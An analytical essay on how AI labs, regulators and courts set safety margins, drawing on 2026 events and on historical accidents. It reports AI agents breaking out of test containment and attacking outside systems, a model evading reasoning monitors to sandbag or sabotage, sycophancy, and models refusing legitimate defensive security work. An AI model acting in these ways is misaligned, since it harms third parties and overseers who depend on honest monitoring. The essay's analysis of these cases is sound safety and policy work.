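The dispute also led Anthropic to start working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores from 0 to 4, depending on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 regardless of the other three factors. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would probably score 0.

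One weakness of the scale is that "existing tools" include other labs' models, so the same jailbreak is rated less serious whenever a rival releases a stronger model. Anthropic intends the baseline to move. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that would have been a serious discovery in 2021 but that every scanner now detects. A moving baseline makes sense for a flaw people have had years to fix, but it makes less sense for a general skill at finding new flaws, which can do just as much damage when three models have it as when one does.

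### A narrower biology filter

On 7 August Anthropic changed the biology filter, which cut the number of questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff had rewritten the rules that define dangerous biology, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new examples. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results more freely, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

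Anthropic described the change as partly a better detector and partly a relaxation. It said the filter had become better at telling harmless biology from dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Its diagram also shows the blocking line moving closer to the dangerous requests, which shrinks the safety margin as Anthropic defines it.

The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new filter misses more dangerous questions than the launch filter did. Suppose people ask a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous, and the launch filter blocks 900,000, including all 100. After an 85% cut, the new filter blocks 135,000, which could include all 100 dangerous questions or only 90. Because the launch filter blocked almost everything, it can't have missed many openly dangerous questions, and the new filter had little room to do better. It either matched the old one or missed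 more, and outsiders need to know how many more.

Anthropic checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions, but it didn't publish a miss rate with the update. It could show whether the new filter misses more than the old one by running both on the same dangerous questions, some plain and some disguised, and publishing the share each caught. The test would have to be large, because a filter that catches all of 300 questions could still have a true miss rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 questions, that limit falls to 0.1%. Publishing the totals wouldn't tell attackers which questions get through, and an outside body could write the questions to keep Anthropic from training the filter on them.

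The change was probably still right, because the launch setting was a stopgap and someone asking what a blood test means poses almost no danger. But Anthropic published a number only for the benefit of the change, not for any added risk.

Professional biologists gained much less from the update. Fable 5 still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for drug development. Instead, the company offers a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards.

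Under the threshold rule, verification helps because it changes the odds that a request is harmful. Suppose Anthropic blocks any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A virology question might have a 1 in 1,000 chance when a stranger asks it, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance when a verified researcher does. Anthropic would then block the question from the stranger but allow it from the researcher. Those odds depend on how good the checks are, though, since criminals can steal verified accounts and verified scientists can have bad intentions.

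### OpenAI holds Astra back

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened security.

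On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI wrote those requirements and judged when it had met them.

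OpenAI will lose more work to the closer monitoring in the long run than to the two-week pause. It had previously focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous, but from 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing power the work needs, so OpenAI can do about 17% less of that work with a fixed supply of chips.

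No outside body had ordered OpenAI to delay Astra's release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The government was still working out how to review new models. In a post quoted by SmarterX, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

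### Was the evidence strong enough to release Astra?

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later but gave only a small group access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get past safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI's separate classifiers may stop some that the model itself doesn't refuse.

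OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests against attackers who adapt over many attempts, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra safeguards used in the customer product. The results are useful for judging the model, but estimating the residual risk requires the share of attacks that get past the model and the safeguards together.

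OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack something even without a malicious user. It built traps from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how the traps related to Astra's training and to warn that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

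The most worrying result concerns OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

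OpenAI saw this mainly when it asked for such behaviour, and Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol overall. But OpenAI was extending its monitoring to every customer's use of Astra with tools just as the monitoring became less reliable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the problem on release day, because outsiders would have struggled to find it.

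### What strict access costs defenders

The small group with full access to Astra's hacking abilities includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, once it is confident the safeguards are well calibrated. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so the company has a commercial reason to widen access soon.

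Astra's safeguards are stricter for everyone else than OpenAI ultimately wants, and stricter still for accounts it considers high-risk. The monitor can stop a task partway through if it detects signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, even if the task has no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

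Hugging Face had already experienced this problem. When it tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the July attack against it, they refused because of a filter meant to hinder attackers, and the company turned to an open-source Chinese model instead.

OpenAI soon began using Astra to power "dots", always-on agents covered in an appendix it added to the system card on 29 September. An agent that runs all day has more chances to do damage while nobody is watching, so the same error rate can lead to more accidents even if OpenAI leaves every filter unchanged.

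### Who could have refused?

The table compares the two releases.

| | Fable 5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the margin? | Anthropic at launch and in August; Anthropic under government pressure in June | OpenAI |
| When did the delay come? | After release, with almost three weeks of lost access | Before release, for several weeks |
| Who bore most of the cost? | Customers and Anthropic | OpenAI, plus customers who waited longer |
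| What did the lab publish about misses? | Detailed results for hacking, but no miss rate with the biology update | Refusal rates for the model, and weaknesses in its monitoring |

Neither company put a price on its delay, though OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Customers suffer less from a delay before release, because they haven't yet built their work around the model. Anthropic said it had already deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when it had to switch the model off. But its customers could use other Claude models throughout, and Anthropic reported no loss of training time from the suspension.

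Before launch, only people inside each company could refuse. For Astra, those people were OpenAI's leadership or its board. For Fable 5, they were Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and possibly the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which have a say only when a Risk Report relies heavily on a marginal risk argument.

In the June dispute, Anthropic argued that Fable 5's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This is a marginal risk argument, but Anthropic may not have relied on it when approving the release. Even if it did, it is unclear whether the board and the Trust had to approve the release, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a system card and left a fuller account of the biological risks to a later Risk Report.

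The US government stopped Fable 5 three days after launch, using its power over exports. It could presumably have done the same to Astra, but OpenAI didn't need its permission to release the model. The UK institute had found ways past some of Fable 5's filters, but it could only report them to Anthropic, which launched the model while the testing continued.

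## What can governments require of AI labs?

The US government could stop Fable 5 because its export controls happened to cover the model, not because it had a general power to decide how safe a model must be. Governments that want a more regular way to control safety margins can write three kinds of rule:

- The government sets the limit itself, as with a speed limit.
- The lab sets its own limit and has to justify it to a regulator, much as the maker of a new medical device does with the FDA.
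- The lab discloses its limit, and the public judges it.

Governments have set limits themselves mainly where the harm is easy to define. A European Union ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the schedule in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Neither the EU nor the United States has set a maximum probability of catastrophe for frontier models.

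### Europe makes labs defend their own limit

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may comply in other ways. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

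The safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is unusual in explicitly requiring a "safety margin". For each systemic risk, a lab must first define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. The lab then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin in case the model improves after the tests, the testers failed to draw out everything it can do, or attackers get round the safeguards (Measure 4.1).

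The lab may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable (Measure 4.2). Otherwise it must reduce the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, and then assess it again. Before release, it sends the regulator a report that justifies its decision, gives details of the safety margin, and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2).

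The lab still chooses its own danger tier and safety margin. Suppose two labs use the same 100-point test of hacking skill. One puts its danger tier at 60 and keeps a margin of 10 points, so it strengthens its safeguards once a model scores 50. The other puts its tier at 85, keeps a margin of 5, and acts at 80. A model that scores 70 needs stronger safeguards at the first lab but not at the second, and both labs could comply if they can defend their choices. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin, which gives the regulator grounds to object, but it doesn't specify a number. A lab may even express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate".

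A lab that relaxes its policy must record how and why in a changelog and give the regulator the unredacted version within five business days. A lab must therefore explain a rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026, but it does not need permission in advance.

The Code also accepts one narrow marginal risk argument. A lab doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little.

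### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists these powers. The Commission can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

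So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations during tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that both labs had already volunteered documents but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

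*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. In early December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research, which is an obstacle to any case against the labs because both labs' break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. Signatories of the Code promise to manage risks during development as well, but that promise is voluntary and probably can't change what the law covers.

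The Commission also depends on labs to report what went wrong. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate attack by its agents on the software library RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents but doesn't make it entirely clear how serious they must be, and in practice the lab makes that judgement first.

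Checking a lab's justification also takes skilled staff. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The EU does have some independent evidence, because its cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 and Astra in September and began testing them.

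### California and New York make labs publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any outside testing.

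SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one way, by requiring a company to follow the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law penalizes broken commitments but not weak ones, it gives cautious labs a reason to promise less.

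Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face attack might not have counted unless it fell into a separate category for models that deceive their developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's law by forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. When it takes effect in January 2027, labs will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

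These fines are tiny for a large lab. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. The state laws work mostly by giving journalists, investors and rivals something to check.

### The federal government

No federal law sets a limit on frontier AI risk or requires labs to publish a safety framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models largely through voluntary agreements with the labs, which its predecessor began signing in 2024. The center's opinion mattered more than usual in the Fable 5 dispute because the Commerce Department had already blocked the model.

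President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 could not create a licensing system by itself, because an order can only direct federal agencies to use powers they already have. Two months later, OpenAI was still sharing information about Astra voluntarily.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed clause in a defence bill that would have blocked state laws on AI risks (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Congress left the clause out. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law.

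| | Kind of rule | Who picks the acceptable risk? | Maximum fine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Set and justify | The lab, but the AI Office can object | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August; requests for information sent |
| California's SB 53 | Disclose, then follow | The lab | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
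| New York's RAISE Act | Disclose, then follow | The lab | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### California takes OpenAI to court

Courts can also impose a limit afterwards by deciding that a company was not careful enough. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

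Bonta makes two claims against OpenAI, both under laws that weren't written for AI. The first alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public with promises of secure test environments and close monitoring that it didn't provide. The second alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights or safety.

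The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta also criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards from the models it tests. This is the weakest part of the complaint, because testers need to see what a model can do without them. Under the EU's Code, labs should give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. But a lab that removes a model's own safeguards has to rely on containment and monitoring, so the allegations that these were poor are much more serious.

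OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's three break-ins support the claim that the problem is widespread. These models could be very hard to contain, but the whole industry's safety margin could also be too thin.

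California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total depends on what counts as a violation, since a defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

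The court's order could matter more than the money, because if a judge told OpenAI how to contain its test models, the state would in effect have set a limit for one company. But courts are slow compared with AI development, and OpenAI released Astra, a more capable model, between the attack and the lawsuit.

### Should the labs set the level?

Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that regulators should begin with broad principles, watch closely how labs apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. Labs know their models best, and safety methods are too new to write into law. The tests also change quickly. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research twice between April and July 2026, but the Code's drafters suggested updating the safety chapter about every two years. A legal threshold based on a particular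 test could become useless before anyone updated it.

Bonta argues for government requirements by pointing to labs' self-interest, alleging that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Even Amodei, who runs a lab, wants binding rules. A common minimum standard would weaken labs' excuse that their rivals are less careful.

Labs' knowledge is a good reason to let them design the tests, but not to let them decide how much danger other people should face. The EU's approach could separate these two jobs over time. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and detailed justifications from the labs that signed the Code, so it can compare their safety margins and challenge the thinnest. If it published the margins it had rejected, with sensitive details removed, other labs would have a minimum to meet.

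## What pushes organisations to accept thinner margins?

The people running a system have to keep to its safety margin while meeting deadlines and budgets, no matter who set the margin. Tesla's rolling stop relaxed a margin under written conditions. Other margins shrink through years of small savings that nobody adds up, or because people get used to warning signs.

### Drifting towards an unseen boundary

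In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place inside three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third may cause an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of doing things to avoid overload. Both habits move the work towards the accident boundary. People notice costs and workload every day, but they rarely know how close they are to an accident.

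Backup protections can make a thinner margin harder to notice. Suppose a ferry company makes 1,000 sailings a year and has three independent checks against a fatal mistake, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If an accident requires all three to fail, the company should expect one every 1,000 years. If the crew stops doing one of the checks, the expected rate rises to one every 10 years. Yet there is a 61% chance that the next five years will pass without an accident, and the crew may conclude that the check was a waste of time.

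Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Separate parts of the business had added equipment, allowed overloaded trucks and too many passengers, changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see how the others had affected the ship's safety. Uber's test cars had a similar weakness, because the one-second braking delay relied on an operator who was looking away.

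Rasmussen doubted that simply adding margin would help, since people under pressure tend to use it up. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps them going. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it, which he thought could be safer than demanding a large margin that would erode unpredictably.

That is good advice where engineers can find the boundary. A robot integrator can measure stopping distances, but no AI lab knows exactly which test score marks the start of serious danger, so labs still need the larger margin. Rasmussen also drew heavily on accidents, and many companies face the same pressures without having one, so his theory doesn't show how often drift ends in disaster.

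### How NASA got used to damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA kept flying shuttles when it had known for years that gas was damaging the rings.

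The designers had expected no damage to the seal. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they investigated, decided that the seal had enough margin to tolerate it, and kept flying. The shuttle had come back safely, so the next case of similar damage looked normal, and slightly worse damage looked only slightly abnormal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

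At one point NASA claimed a safety factor of three for the space shuttle's O-rings, because gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, rejected this. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks under its expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through. A safety factor is meant to cover unexpected loads, but the rings were burning on ordinary flights.

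The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold would stiffen the O-rings. The company recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. The managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

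One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night its engineers had to prove that this one wasn't. They couldn't, because their charts covered mainly the flights with damage, and one of those was at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant.

The commission also looked at the flights without O-ring damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. This would not have proved that Challenger would fail, but it would have been ample reason to wait if NASA had still been requiring proof of safety.

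NASA's managers had reason to question Thiokol's new temperature limit, which the company proposed hours before a launch, with thin data, after approving earlier flights with known damage. Vaughan concluded that the managers mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable, so they did not knowingly gamble with seven lives to keep to a schedule. That seems fair for the years of gradual acceptance, but less so for the evening before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers objected openly and the company overruled them.

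AI labs have sometimes required proof that a model is safe and sometimes proof that it is dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI treated Astra as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out. In April 2025, however, it released an update to the model behind ChatGPT even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, because the formal tests looked fine and users in a trial liked it. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later wrote that releasing it had been the wrong call.

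### A race between two teams

Competition can thin margins even if everyone knows exactly where the danger is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

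A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

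Suppose *n* teams all choose the same *s*, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε × *s* × *e*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the two amounts are equal:

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When there are two teams and *e* and µ both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table shows why they don't stay at complete safety.

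| | Team A succeeds | Team B succeeds | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose complete safety | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A cuts its safety to 0.8, B doesn't | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Both choose 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Team A gains a little by cutting its safety margin first, which gives Team B a reason to follow. By the time neither team can gain from another change, both have halved their chance of success.

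The result depends heavily on the inputs. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams, if *e* falls to 0.5, so that losing to a rival's working AI is only half as bad as a disaster, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. The same happens if µ doubles.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if each learns both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to skip precautions, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. This weakens the case for labs publishing their test scores, but not the case for publishing their safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that checking each other's precautions and agreeing to keep them could help teams escape the race, but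 the model doesn't include that option.

The model's results depend mostly on the assumptions that there is a single prize and that precautions always slow a team down. Real labs release one AI model after another and share the market, and a careless release can lose customers to a careful rival. Some safety work also makes an AI model more useful. On the other hand, the model assumes that a team suffers fully from any disaster it causes, whereas a company can lose no more than its assets. The model explains how sensible people could end up running a risk that none of them wants, but its percentages don't estimate the actual chance of an AI disaster.

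### What is known about pressure on AI labs

The most direct evidence concerns testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Both accounts could be true, because automation can speed up known tests without necessarily helping testers devise new ones.

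Pressure had not eased by 2026. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote in a memo quoted by WIRED that the company was training models much faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly", and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. The memo is strong evidence of time pressure because a senior executive wrote it to his own staff, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any particular test.

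Rivals' release dates affect the labs' plans. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and a new model, GPT-5.2, followed within two weeks. OpenAI said it had been working on the model for months, so the timing alone doesn't show that it rushed the safety checks.

Users also push for smaller margins, because they notice when a chatbot refuses to help. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. OpenAI would therefore relax the restrictions in most cases. He also said that it had new tools for dealing with the serious problems, so by his account the change was partly due to better detection. OpenAI did not publish figures showing how many vulnerable users the old and new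 settings would miss.

Share offerings add further pressure because investors want growth. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the reported changes to the preparedness team were part of a "streamlining process" before OpenAI's planned offering, after Altman asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. That arrangement could work well, and the timing of the reorganisation doesn't prove that the offering reduced safety.

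OpenAI's record gives some reason for suspicion, though. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, then dissolved the team within a year. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Next Web, OpenAI had closed two more safety teams by February 2026.

Some Anthropic investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Amodei kept giving the warnings, so the report is evidence of investor pressure but doesn't show that the pressure worked.

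Commercial pressure doesn't decide every case. OpenAI paused work on Astra while it was preparing to sell shares, days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic announced its own pause in November, when its shares were already trading.

### What pushes the other way

An accident can cost far more than the delay that would have prevented it. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It gave cost and competition as its reasons, but losing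 its permits and the public's trust had made both problems worse.

Recalls are a weaker deterrent for companies that can fix faults over the internet. A carmaker that recalls faulty brakes has to pay garages to replace them, but Tesla and Waymo can often fix their software remotely. California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips probably worries the company more than a recall, because it stops Waymo from selling those trips.

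Lawsuits can quickly push a company to widen its safety margin. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Within days the company announced parental controls, and introduced them in September. About two weeks later, Altman announced the relaxation for other users. OpenAI was under pressure from the lawsuit to restrict ChatGPT more and from the complaints to restrict it less, and it tried to satisfy both by separating teenagers from adults.

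Large customers can also push for either wider or thinner margins. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems has good reason to demand strict limits. But in early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk.

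The risk of losing skilled staff may be the labs' most immediate reason for caution. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August 2026, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. This is one outsider's opinion, but it is plausible because a lab can't easily replace the people who build its models.

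Managers feel most of the pressures for caution only now and then, as with Rasmussen's accident boundary. Revenue figures arrive every month and a rival may release a model in any week, but a lawsuit or a ban usually comes after somebody has been hurt or something has visibly gone wrong. A company that has been lucky so far may underestimate the risk of either.

### What happens to people who object

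An employee who sees a safety margin shrinking can warn the company before anyone gets hurt. Whether that works depends on what the employee risks by giving the warning, and aviation has tested this more thoroughly than any other industry.

The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. They are supposed to represent the regulator, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A US House committee later published results from a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of these employees had known of safety problems and not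 told the FAA.

The case for delegation is serious. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and the FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But the survey shows that putting a regulator's representative inside a company doesn't make that person independent, although the 39% of respondents who reported pressure didn't necessarily approve anything unsafe, since people can resist pressure.

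Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA now approves the employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Boeing also reorganised the unit. In 2024 an expert panel found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, had no regulator supporting him. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures and no incident-reporting system, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About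 Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. He also alleges that executives approved a safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements, and that the company scaled the plan back after investors had seen a fairly thorough version.

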